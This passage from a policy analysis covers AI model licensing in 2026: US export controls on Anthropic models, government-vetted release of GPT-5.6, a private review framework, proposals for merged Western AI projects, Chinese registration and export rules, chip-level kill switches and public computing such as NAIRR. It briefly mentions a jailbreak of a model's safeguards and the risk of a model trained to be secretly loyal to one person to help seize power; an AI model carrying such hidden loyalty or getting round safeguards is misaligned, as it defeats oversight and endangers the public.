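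The government began to relent on 26 June, when Lutnick allowed more than 100 US institutions to use Mythos. That day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies, all approved by the government. Two White House offices had asked for the limit. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request to an American AI company before a launch. OpenAI had expected to stagger the release, but not to have the government approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

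| Model | Who had no access | From | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | All customers | 12 June | 1 July |
| Mythos 5 | All Glasswing partners | 12 June | 26 June for more than 100 US institutions, later for others |
| GPT-5.6 | Everyone except about 20 companies at first | 26 June | 9 July |

The date Mythos returned to foreign partners is less certain. Lutnick lifted the export controls on 30 June, but Anthropic said the same day that it was still working with the government to bring back the remaining American and foreign partners. The next day it announced that it had restored access to both models, but it did not mention those partners.

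Lutnick lifted the controls conditionally. According to DW, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, and Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls. On 8 July, OpenAI got clearance for a broad launch of GPT-5.6, and it released the model the next day.

The White House then finished the framework that the June order called for. Officials presented it to companies on 4 August but had no plans to publish it, Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Outsiders know about its contents from leaks. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes a voluntary review of up to 30 days for closed models that have "state-of-the-art" abilities and pose national security risks. Neither term is clearly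 defined, according to Nolan's source. The framework appears not to cover open-weight models.

### How a voluntary review can work like a licence

A disclaimer in section 3(c) of the June order bars anyone from reading that section as authorising a mandatory licence. This is weaker than Sacks's description of the disclaimer as one that "expressly forbids" a licensing regime, reported in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). An agency can still require a licence under another law, and section 5 preserves all the powers that agencies already have. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Lutnick used one of those powers, which covers emerging technologies under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used it before.

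The review is therefore voluntary, but a developer that skips it risks having its model withdrawn. Suppose a new model earns the same amount every day until rivals catch up with it. Skipping a 30-day review adds 30 days of sales. If officials then withdraw the model for 19 days, as happened with Fable, the developer still gains 11 days of sales. If the chance of withdrawal were 50%, the withdrawal would have to last more than 60 days for the expected loss of sales alone to make the review worthwhile.

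The length of the Fable ban alone would not be enough to make companies submit, but the threat is stronger because nobody knew in advance how long the ban would last. Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice" and threatened criminal and civil penalties.

Because the test is classified, a developer cannot tell whether its model is above the threshold, so the safe course is to ask. Asking tells officials that the model exists and when it might be ready, and they can then request changes that no rule requires. The order creates no rights that a court can enforce, so a developer cannot sue under it if the review takes longer than 30 days.

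Government contracts can also make voluntary standards compulsory. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) describes how this happened with the Cybersecurity Framework, voluntary guidelines that a federal standards agency issued in 2014. In 2016, federal auditors began using its categories to judge agencies' security. In 2017, an executive order required agencies to adopt it, and those that implemented it poorly risked losing technology funding. Contractors had to adopt it too, and several states gave companies that used it some protection against lawsuits over data breaches.

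If agencies bought only AI models that had passed the federal review, a company that wanted government customers would have little choice but to take part. But this route has limits. The Cybersecurity Framework remains voluntary for most private companies, and Liu contrasts it with President Obama's 2012 privacy principles, which never became law. The government could not make Facebook adopt them because it was not a Facebook customer.

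### Dean Ball, the Center for American Progress and the administration

Dean Ball, who proposed the private auditors described earlier, called the new order an involuntary approval system as soon as Trump signed it. By 26 June he thought events had proved him right. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. Ball did not object to all government review, and had earlier argued for a short period in which officials could examine new models before release.

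Ball also argued, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), that each week of delay makes it harder to recover the cost of training a leading model, because the model earns its best profits in the few months before competitors match it. He added that investors in data centres expect to sell to the whole world and would not spend $100 billion to serve a hundred approved companies. Ball has since joined OpenAI, which would benefit from faster approvals.

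His point about delay is strongest when one company has to wait and its rivals do not. If every leading developer waits 30 days, their order stays the same, as in a joint slowdown. They lose ground mainly to open-weight developers, who do not appear to face the review. Several of the strongest open-weight developers are Chinese.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the main danger is political. It says that no single step by the administration amounted to licensing, but that together the steps let the president decide which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. It gives the hypothetical examples of the Republican National Committee getting a powerful model before an election while the Democrats do not, and of officials blocking a company that competes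 with one the president's family has invested in. There is no evidence that either has happened. The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and it wants Congress to give presidents a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional veto.

The administration rejects the comparison with licensing. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the White House said when it issued the order that it was not overseeing AI models, because oversight would be "overreach" and would harm free speech and innovation. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that officials said they had acted against Anthropic because it did not take Amazon's warning seriously. A Commerce Department spokesman said they had dealt with the problem in only two weeks. A source familiar with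 the OpenAI request told Axios that the government intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities, not because it wanted tighter control of the industry.

That explanation fits the facts fairly well, since two companies with similarly capable models faced restrictions within two weeks. But it also supports Ball's description. If every model above a certain level of ability needs officials' agreement before the public can use it, developers are in much the same position as licence applicants, whatever the government calls the requirement.

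### Head starts and government contacts

The companies selected for early access to GPT-5.6 had it for 13 days before the public did. Glasswing's original partners had Mythos Preview for about two months before Anthropic released Fable. Early access was meant to let these companies fix flaws before attackers found them, but it could also help a software company sell a safer product than its competitors. Frazier and Rozenshtein warn that companies outside the group may be less prepared for attacks, though they think the security benefit justifies that risk.

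It is not known whether early access won any partner new customers, and 13 days is probably too short to matter much. Repeated early access could matter more. If a developer released four leading models a year and gave the same partners each one 30 days early, those partners would have exclusive use of the best version for 120 days, or a third of the year. A duty to serve every qualified customer would reduce this advantage.

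Both leading developers had direct access to the officials making the decisions. OpenAI's Sam Altman met White House staff in early June and discussed GPT-5.6 with Lutnick two days before its limited release. Anthropic's technical staff met officials nearly every day after the export controls began. Such access matters more when the requirements are unwritten, because a company can find out what officials want only by talking to them.

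Small companies have complained about this, but there is little evidence that it has harmed them. Forlini's sources said that various smaller companies attended the August meeting along with Meta, Microsoft and the others, while Nolan's source said that only a handful of companies attended. The models whose reviews became public all came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A start-up with a weaker model would not have needed approval, so it is still unclear how officials would treat a newcomer that caught up with the leaders.

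Smaller and open-weight developers also worry that customers will come to prefer "government-approved" closed models. As with private certificates, this could happen even though nothing requires customers to insist on approval. But being outside the framework also lets open-weight developers release models without a 30-day wait. This advantage is more certain than the loss of customers, because it follows directly from the reported terms, while the loss depends on how customers react to approvals they may never hear about.

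The amount of help officials come to expect from developers could also be a barrier. Before launching Fable, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards. To rebuild its relationship with the government, it promised to provide staff to work alongside federal testers and a "significant compute allocation" for the testers' research. Few start-ups could offer anything similar. On the day Trump signed the order, Kristian Stout warned in ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) that the review could become a bottleneck that only the richest incumbents could get through. Anthropic's promises show how that might happen, although no rule requires other companies to match them.

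One reported term could hurt leading developers more than newcomers that are still catching up. During the review, companies would have to keep the model in a high-security environment and limit their own employees' access to it. Leading developers use their newest models to write code and do research, so a month of limited access would slow their work on the next model.

### Power to punish a leading developer

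The export controls are evidence that licensing does not always protect incumbents, because Anthropic, the company that lost most from them, was one of the industry's leaders. In *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (15 June 2026), two researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai argued that the mandatory tests Anthropic was asking for would burden smaller rivals and reduce the competition it faced. But they also concluded that the controls had seriously harmed Anthropic's business, and that a close relationship with the state can backfire on a company.

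Other incumbents could benefit when officials restrict one company's model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 remained available while Fable was off the market, so customers who needed a capable model had an alternative. A discretionary approval system may therefore shift customers between leading companies, depending on whom officials restrict, more than it protects those companies as a group. It could still harm newcomers. Anthropic had older models to sell and enough money to wait, but a young company in the same position might have had neither.

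The government's conflict with Anthropic makes its motives hard to judge. Earlier in 2026, the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Reuters reports that the administration retaliated by putting it on a national security blacklist. When the Commerce Department then used an untried power against Anthropic, many people suspected that this was another punishment.

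Some evidence also counts against the suspicion that the administration was punishing Anthropic. Amazon's researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards, though Anthropic thought it minor. OpenAI, which was on better terms with the administration, faced restrictions two weeks later. Lutnick also lifted the controls within three weeks, sooner than might be expected if they were a punishment. But the administration treated the two companies differently. OpenAI discussed its launch with officials for about a month and never had to withdraw a product already on sale. Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw Fable, according to a source who spoke to Fortune. The difference might reflect politics, or only that Fable was already public when the warning came, and outsiders cannot tell which without a published standard.

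Semafor reported that officials in Europe and other allied countries were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington. If foreign customers respond by buying from local developers, American controls could help newcomers abroad, though a few weeks of disruption may not be enough to make customers switch.

### Secret discretion and published rules

On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress sent Lutnick 12 questions about the controls (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked which laws he relied on, what evidence he had, and whether other companies' models had the same abilities. They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted, and who would decide. Under a well-designed licensing system, a company could look up most of these answers before it applied.

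| | Practice in 2026 | A published system |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Classified test and undefined terms | Developers can check in advance whether they need approval |
| Deadline | Up to 30 days for the government's early access, none for ending a ban | A fixed date for each decision |
| Reasons | A letter without technical details | A written explanation, with dangerous details removed |
| Court review | None under the order, very little under export law | A judge can examine the evidence |

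There are good arguments for keeping some of this secret. If the NSA published its test questions, developers could train their models to do well or badly on them, and attackers would learn which abilities the government feared most. The NSA could still publish the kinds of ability it tests, which models it covers and how long a decision takes. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants binding AI rules, objected that the framework could not work as a rulebook if only technology companies knew what was in it.

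Discretion can also be faster. Fable was unavailable for 19 days, and a published procedure might have kept it off the market for longer, since a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could last 45 days. But with a published procedure, Anthropic would have known what to fix and could have checked whether OpenAI had to meet the same standard.

Deadlines help only if the agency has enough staff to prevent queues. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a three-month period in which companies released six leading models. If a testing team took 30 days per model and tested one at a time, it would finish three in that period and leave three waiting. Publishing the queue's order would make favouritism easier to spot.

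Court review matters most when the government may be exceeding its powers. Export control experts told Reuters that companies generally do not export AI models but let customers use them remotely, which the export regulations do not control. The members of Congress also asked whether the department had followed the public notice process that the 2018 act requires before it controls an emerging technology. No court has settled either question. Anthropic complied and negotiated rather than sue. The act exempts most decisions under it from the usual rules for challenging federal agencies, so a lawsuit would have required a harder argument, such as that Lutnick had no authority at all or had violated the Constitution.

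Even with better access to the courts, a start-up might not be able to afford a case or stay in business until it ended. Clear criteria and a short deadline would help small companies more, because they don't depend on a lawsuit. The right to sue is more useful to a company of Anthropic's size, although a ruling in its favour would also limit what officials could do to other developers.

### The September accord

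On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with Trump called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". An independent auditor would check each company's internal controls, and a committee of the company's board would review the results, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Neither step involves government approval of a release.

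Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other". He also planned to appoint an overseer, chosen after consulting the industry, and a committee of about ten people. The announcement included no enforcement mechanism, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. But the government still has the export powers it used in June, so a company that broke its promises might be punished anyway.

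The accord puts no duties on companies that did not sign it, so for now it raises no barrier to newcomers. That could change, because the text suggests that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law over time. Such a law would burden small developers most unless Congress exempted them, as most pending bills would.

Having companies police each other could also harm competition, as the Fable case shows. Amazon sells access to Claude through its cloud service and develops its own models, so it had reasons both to help Anthropic and to harm it. There is no evidence that Amazon reported the jailbreak to hurt a rival. But its report led to the withdrawal of Anthropic's best product, and other developers will have noticed that a warning to the White House can have this effect.

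A common standard for judging jailbreaks would make it easier for officials to dismiss a trivial report. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It would score each jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. A flaw that weaker models can also find would score low on the first criterion, which would have helped Anthropic in June. The company has invited other developers to join, and a newcomer would have good reason to accept, since officials might one day use the standard to decide whether its model stays on the market.

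## National champions and merged national projects

A government that decides which models may go on sale can also help the developer it prefers. A national champion is a developer that a state favours through approvals, contracts, ownership or privileged access to chips. Licensing doesn't have to create a national champion, but some conditions governments might attach to a licence would make it easier to do so. A few proposals would go further and merge the leading developers into one project.

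### How a licence can pick a winner

Security conditions could make developers depend on the state. The research institute RAND has defined five levels of protection against theft of a model's parameters, and a determined foreign government could defeat anything below the top two. Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge noted in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that no company had reached even the third. Belfield expects companies to need help from intelligence agencies to reach the top levels. The companies' staff might also have to be citizens, give investigators details of their finances and work in windowless rooms without their phones.

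Suppose a leading developer has fixed costs of $3.3 billion a year, in line with the FRONTIER Act's top tier of $10 billion over three years, and the highest level of security adds $1 billion. In the earlier model of entry, the added cost alone would shrink a market of five such firms to four. The security requirement would reduce competition more if the agencies helped only companies they trusted, because a developer without their help might not qualify however much it spent.

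Governments could also sell or withhold access to chips. Belfield suggests letting only developers that accept oversight buy the newest chips in large numbers. The Defense Production Act already lets the US government put its own orders first. If a favoured developer got each generation of chips 18 months early, and computing became 30% cheaper every year, its rivals would pay about 1.7 times as much for the same computation. A year's lag in methods raises the cost more, by a factor of about three, but a company can reduce that lag by hiring better researchers, while it can't make its own advanced chips.

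Government contracts can support several developers or only one. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. If it had chosen a single company, that company would have gained income, as well as experience with classified data that would help it win the next contract. A developer can also lose the government's favour suddenly, as Anthropic did when the administration blacklisted it the following year.

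A state that owns part of a developer has a financial reason to favour it. If a government holds 10% of one developer, and refusing a licence to a rival would raise that developer's value by $20 billion, the refusal would add $2 billion to the value of the government's stake. Equal stakes in all the leading developers would remove the reason to favour one of them, but the government would still gain by protecting them all from newcomers.

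Even a small stake can give a government influence. In 2021 a Chinese state-owned company bought 1% of a subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and got the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. The US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 but got no seat on the board. Both cases show that governments are willing to buy shares in technology companies, but neither is evidence that a licensing agency has favoured a developer its government partly owns.

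### The allied partnership

Belfield proposes a partnership between the US government, its democratic allies and companies such as Nvidia, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic. It would train the largest models in clusters that US security agencies protect. Aguirre's Future of Life Institute funded Belfield's work. Belfield's main precedent is the F-35 fighter programme, which gave allies that paid more a larger share of the technology and earlier deliveries, but became notorious for delays and overspending.

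| Phase | What the partnership does | What happens to other developers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Members agree on funding and order the next generation of chips in advance | They compete for the remaining chips |
| 2 | It builds a cluster and trains a first leading model | Some join as partners |
| 3 | If the pilot works, it buys newer chips and trains a larger model | Those outside face a publicly funded project |
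| 4 | It absorbs the remaining private and national projects | Those outside make smaller models or adapt the partnership's |
| 5 | It makes monitoring agreements with adversaries | Their position stays the same |

In the fourth phase, chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually only to the partnership, for a set period. Other developers could buy those chips once the partnership had moved on to the next generation. Private developers would not be banned from training leading models, but the delay could exclude a company as effectively as refusing it a licence, and the company might have no official decision to challenge in court.

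Customers could use the partnership's models directly, or buy from licensed companies and public bodies that had adapted their own copies. Those sellers could compete on price and service, but they would all depend on the partnership, which could raise its charges or withhold its best model.

Belfield accepts that merging the projects would concentrate the industry further, "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". If the four were equal in size, the concentration index would rise from 2,500 to its maximum of 10,000. Belfield also expects more bureaucracy and less variety in how people build AI, and calls for oversight by Congress and the courts.

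The main economic argument for the merger is that rising costs will exclude almost everyone anyway. Belfield projected training runs of 10^29 FLOP by 2030, on clusters costing hundreds of billions of dollars, but added that the case would be much weaker if better algorithms reduced the need for computing. Anthropic's figures for training Claude suggest that they have, at least in part. Running experiments and serving customers still require enormous data centres, but it no longer looks likely that a single training run will soon cost more than any company can pay.

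Belfield also compares the partnership with private development and with a project run by one country. Belfield ranks the partnership first for legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace and resisting misuse. It ranks second to a national project for security, and last for feasibility. These are one researcher's judgements, and competition isn't among the seven criteria. In ranking legitimacy, Belfield assumes that several democratic governments would hold the project to account, yet expects the United States to make the decisions after consulting its allies, who could complain or leave if they disagreed.

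### One Western project or several

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson take a different view in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), published by Forethought, a research group that studies how societies should prepare for advanced AI. They call the effects of a merger very uncertain, but their best guess is that it would do more harm than good by concentrating power.

A merger would end the race between Western companies. Hadshar and Davidson think regulation could also slow that race, and that companies sometimes compete to be safer, for example by looking for faults in each other's models. Pooling chips might also extend America's lead over China, which would give the United States more time to slow down when AI became dangerous. But China could respond by merging its own developers, trying harder to steal American models or even blockading Taiwan, where the most advanced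 chips come from. If pooling chips added six months to America's lead, but bureaucracy took away two and a Chinese merger took away four, the lead would be no longer than before.

Countries might be able to avoid a race without merging AI projects. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, gives an example with two countries. The chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the other does, and 10% if neither rushes. Rushing therefore lowers the risk from 60% to 50% if the other country is rushing, but raises it from 10% to 50% if the other country is going slowly. Two governments that believed these numbers and trusted each other would both go slowly, but a merger designed to win the race would make that trust harder to build. The numbers are only illustrative, and a government that doubted the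 danger might rush anyway.

A single merged project would have fewer systems to defend than several separate ones, and it could get more help from the government. If four companies each have an independent 10% chance of having a model stolen in a year, the chance that at least one does is 34%. A merged project could therefore be three times as likely as any one of them to have a model stolen and still reduce the overall risk. However, Hadshar and Davidson expect a merged project to attract earlier and more serious attacks, and if it grew very large, it would have more staff and buildings to protect. They also think the government could secure several projects by helping them or setting strict standards.

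Their strongest argument is that a single project would concentrate power. Competing developers have to sell good models to survive, which spreads access to AI. A single project could keep its best model for itself or for the president. Fewer outside experts could then expose misuse, such as training a model to be secretly loyal to one person, and a small group with such a model might be able to seize control of the country. A merged project could promise to let many companies sell its models, but its leaders could reverse that policy. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers a more extreme outcome, in which AI speeds up its own improvement so much that the first project to build AGI becomes a de facto world government.

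The main reply is that having several projects creates more chances for someone to build an AI that nobody can control. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10% and say that a much higher risk could outweigh their concerns about power. A reader who puts it at 50% may reasonably prefer one slow project, but would still need evidence that it would be slower and more careful than several regulated ones.

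Some supporters of a merger think it will happen anyway because of economies of scale. Hadshar and Davidson answer that a second project can pay for itself if total revenue is more than twice the cost of one project. For example, revenue of $100 billion could support three projects costing $30 billion each. But competition lowers prices. If total revenue fell to $80 billion, three equal projects would each earn about $27 billion and lose money, so only two would survive. That would still not be a monopoly, which antitrust law would usually block.

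The design of a merged project may matter more than the decision to merge. Hadshar and Davidson suggest limiting the project to safety tests and pretraining, and requiring it to share models nearly as good as its best with several companies. Alternatively, developers could stay separate but need a central body's approval to train significantly more capable AI. Such licensing could restrain several developers without merging them.

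### China's registered services and export rules

China already requires public AI services that could shape opinion or mobilise people to register with the authorities. Rules in force since August 2023 cover chatbots and other generative AI. A product that only connects to a registered model needs a separate local registration. MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a timeline from a Berlin institute that studies China, describes this as a licensing system that grew out of a portal for registering recommendation algorithms.

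By 31 October 2026, China had registered 1,245 generative AI services nationally and another 955 products locally, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Four months earlier, the totals were 988 and 598, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). These figures suggest many licensed rivals rather than a few champions. But one company can register several services, and the totals leave out market shares and applicants that failed or gave up.

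China's registration rules have not prevented new companies from reaching the top of its AI industry. DeepSeek and Moonshot both started in 2023, the year the rules took effect, and now compete at or near the top with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.AI and MiniMax. In August 2026, four of the five best open-weight models came from China, according to the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, BOFIT (2026). Nobody knows, however, how many more companies would have tried to compete without the rules.

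The Chinese system is only a rough guide to a safety licence because it was built largely for another purpose. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) identified information control as a central goal of China's AI rules. A company can meet much of that goal by filtering what its chatbot tells people, which is probably much easier than proving that a model can't help someone build a weapon.

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls that would give officials a new way to choose between developers. The proposal would add 40 technologies to the export catalogue, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that 14 of the 40 would be banned from export and 26 restricted. The bans would cover core technology from models trained on key sensitive national data, and agents for defence and critical infrastructure.

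Chan (2026) reports in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* that China's draft export restrictions could apply to models with at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading abilities. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are both that large, though the draft doesn't name them. A parameter threshold exempts most newcomers, and a developer could avoid it by building a slightly smaller model. The abilities test gives officials more discretion.

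China's AI export controls would apply when a company deploys a restricted model overseas, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Foreigners could still use restricted models through websites, apps and other online services. Licensing would be simpler for open-source exports and for Chinese companies that run their own computing centres abroad. This could favour large cloud companies such as Alibaba over a start-up that wants to install its model on a foreign customer's machines. The commerce ministry says that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that the controls are partly meant to prevent misuse.

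Exporters had to start registering some transfers immediately, before the rules were final. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reported that an account linked to the state broadcaster announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas. The two companies may have been favoured, or they may have applied early. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* says Chinese developers had told visitors to a conference that year that they felt no pressure to close their models. But AsiaOne notes that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. So far, China looks more like a market of many supervised rivals than one with a single champion, but the export rules could change that if officials approve some companies much faster than others.

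### The power of a chip controller

Controls built into chips would create a gatekeeper more powerful than most licensing agencies. The "governor" in Keep the Future Human could withhold permission to compute, check where chips are, decide which ones may connect, and limit how fast a model runs. It could also turn a model off without the developer's cooperation, whereas in June 2026 the US government relied on Anthropic obeying a letter to get Fable off the market.

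Even the threat of withholding permission would be effective. In August 2026 Anthropic was earning about $178 million a day, so a week without the controller's permission could cost it more than $1.2 billion in sales. The company might accept an unrelated demand to avoid that loss, and a start-up with one product would be in an even weaker position.

A developer would struggle to buy chips from someone outside the system. Belfield counts only one to three companies at many steps of the AI chip supply chain, compared with six to 59 makers of each item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls. This concentration makes chip controls practical, but it also leaves a developer with no other source of chips if the controller treats it unfairly.

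Critics object that whoever runs such a system could use it to stay in power permanently, especially in a country whose democracy is already weakening. They also dispute Belfield's comparison of the supply of AI models to uranium. Uranium has few uses, and a government can control it without watching everyone who uses electricity. Chips run almost every kind of software, so strict controls on them could affect businesses and private citizens who have nothing to do with dangerous AI. Carlsmith shares much of this concern and warns that many forms of international restraint tend to concentrate power. Carlsmith still wants governments to be able to slow AI down, but accepts that the available methods might be worse than continuing, even if continuing carries a real risk of losing control of AI.

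Aguirre replies that the monitoring could be limited to a few large companies and sizeable clusters, and could collect technical measurements without access to data or models. Outsiders could inspect the software to confirm that it recorded nothing else. This is a good answer to fears of mass surveillance, at least initially. It does less to address the power to switch chips off, because a controller can refuse permission without reading anyone's data.

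Aguirre also concedes that the system would cover smaller clusters as chips got faster. Reaching his reporting threshold now takes roughly 1,000 H100s. If chips doubled in speed every two years, about 30 chips would be enough a decade later. A regulator could raise the threshold, but by then better algorithms might have made even 30 chips dangerous.

A more direct approach would divide control of the switch among several parties. In one design that Belfield describes, chips would start a large training run only after every party had approved it with a cryptographic key. No government could then start a secret run alone, but any one of them could block a competitor. If five governments each had an independent 10% chance of blocking a run for political reasons, 41% of runs would be blocked. Requiring only three approvals would reduce that to less than 1%, but three governments could then approve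 a run that the other two thought dangerous.

The calculation assumes that the governments decide independently, which allies might not. Belfield points out that East Asian allies rely on the United States for defence against China. They would find it hard to refuse an American request, so one government could in practice have control despite the five keys. Giving keys to courts, an international agency or countries outside the alliance would divide authority more convincingly, though each would add to the security risk.

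A deadlock among the parties shuts down an existing developer if its permission has to be renewed, but leaves it in business if its permission continues until most of them vote to withdraw it. Similarly, a deadlock keeps out a newcomer that needs a licence, but not one that the parties only have the power to block.

### Freezing the order of countries

An international agreement can preserve the advantage of the countries that are ahead when they sign it. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 kept their special status, and the other members promised not to acquire any. Belfield proposes a similar agreement for AI, in which participating states would sell advanced chips only to countries whose regulation an international agency had certified. This agreement would continue to keep China away from the leading edge. MIRI's draft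 treaty includes China, but it too would protect the owners of existing models.

Limits on growth can look fair and still preserve a lead. Suppose one country has a million advanced chips and another has 10,000, and an agreement lets each add 10% a year. After five years they have about 1.6 million and 16,000. The ratio is still a hundred to one, and the gap has grown by about 600,000 chips. If the agreement instead gave the second country 20,000 of the 100,000 chips that the first would have added in the first year, the second country's stock would triple within a year.

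Access to models could help countries that will never have many chips. Hadshar and Davidson suggest requiring a leading project to offer cheap access to models close to its best, and to sell other AGI projects the parameters of models trained with a tenth of its best model's effective compute. If past trends in spending, computing prices and methods continued, effective compute would grow about tenfold a year, so a buyer would be about a year behind. Under a fixed compute cap, only methods would improve, and the same rule would leave the buyer two years behind. An agreement that included a cap would need a stricter rule for sharing models to keep the gap at one year.

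Countries with few chips may not have to accept whatever the United States offers. In 2026, 29 countries signed up to a Chinese-led AI organisation based in Shanghai that promises computing infrastructure and training to poorer countries. No major Western democracy joined, according to the Asia Society. An offer of models or chips from China would give countries with few chips some bargaining power with the United States, unless the two powers agreed on common restrictions.

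The terms could also set how votes are shared. In a podcast for Forethought, Hadshar discussed modelling an international AGI project on Intelsat, the satellite organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964. The American member, Comsat, began with 61% of the ownership and votes. Under the permanent agreement of 1973, members' shares depended on their use of the satellites, and no member could cast more than 40% of the votes on the board. A similar rule for AI would let countries that began with few chips gain influence as they used more of the project's computing.

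Intelsat's rules also protected it from competition. Members had to consult it before setting up a rival international network, to ensure that the rival would not cause it significant economic harm. Private companies could compete only after President Reagan decided in 1984 that separate systems were in the national interest. An AI project with fair voting could still keep newcomers out for decades if its members agreed to a similar clause.

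## Public computing power and publicly owned models

Besides restricting incumbents, governments can give newcomers some of the resources they lack. "Public AI" can mean free computing time, a publicly owned model, or a public share of AI companies' profits, and each of these helps different people.

| Remedy | What people get | Barrier it lowers | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public computing time | Hours on advanced chips | The cost of training and testing a model | Lack of methods, staff and customers, and most of the cost of a licence |
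| A public model | A model to use or adapt | Dependence on what private developers choose to sell | The cost of building a rival model |
| A share of profits | Money | None that a new developer faces | Private control over models and their users |

### Computing time in the United States

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers and teachers time on publicly funded supercomputers, plus credits and software that companies donate. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it as a pilot in January 2024 and is now making it permanent, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026). *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations* (Bruch, 2026) reports that about 900 research teams and educators used it in its first two and a half years.

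An award of $35 million over five years pays two supercomputing centres to run the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* notes that this money can't buy hardware or fund research, so NAIRR's capacity depends on other budgets and on donors. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) asks for $655 million for AI of all kinds, down from $965 million in the agency's 2025 plan.

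*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) sets out the terms. Applicants must work for an eligible organisation in the United States, and companies "may be eligible". They submit a proposal of up to three pages, wait up to three months for an answer, and must use their computing time within a year and make the results openly available. That suits a university, but a start-up that hopes to sell its model may not want to publish it. The programme's "Start-Up Projects" are short trials for anyone new to the machines, not a scheme for young companies. NSF says the next phase will create routes for start-ups and small businesses.

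In January 2026, NAIRR's five newest systems had 1,360 chips of the H100 class between them. If each ran all year at 40% of its peak speed, or 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the total would be:

1,360 × (4 × 10^14) × (3.16 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP

The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so NAIRR's newest chips would need 29 years to match it. The older Nvidia chips on the same list would add about a third to the yearly computing total. But other scientists share these machines, so AI projects get only part of this computing power.

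An older, larger estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, put NAIRR's capacity in 2024 at the equivalent of about 5,000 H100s. California Compute, a coalition that campaigns for public computing, still repeats that number, but 87.5% of the capacity came from one supercomputer, Summit, which closed later in 2024. By CSET's figures, NAIRR had allocated 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP to AI projects, less than 3% of what the machines could have done in a year at full speed.

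If the roughly 360 teams that joined each year shared the 1,360 chips evenly, each team would have just under four chips for 12 months, worth about $66,000 at $2 per chip per hour. That is enough to adapt an open-weight model for a particular job, or to run some of the tests a safety case needs. It is about 1% of the cost of the $5 million tool in the earlier example.

Capacity should grow with Horizon, a new NSF supercomputer in Texas that was due to have 4,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Bruch quotes its director as expecting NAIRR users to need it. At the B200 speeds used earlier, those chips could perform about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP a year. If Kaplan is right that training runs of 10^26 FLOP may be enough to stay among the leaders, a single public machine could in principle complete one in under a year, but only by turning away nearly all other users.

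### CalCompute and Europe's AI factories

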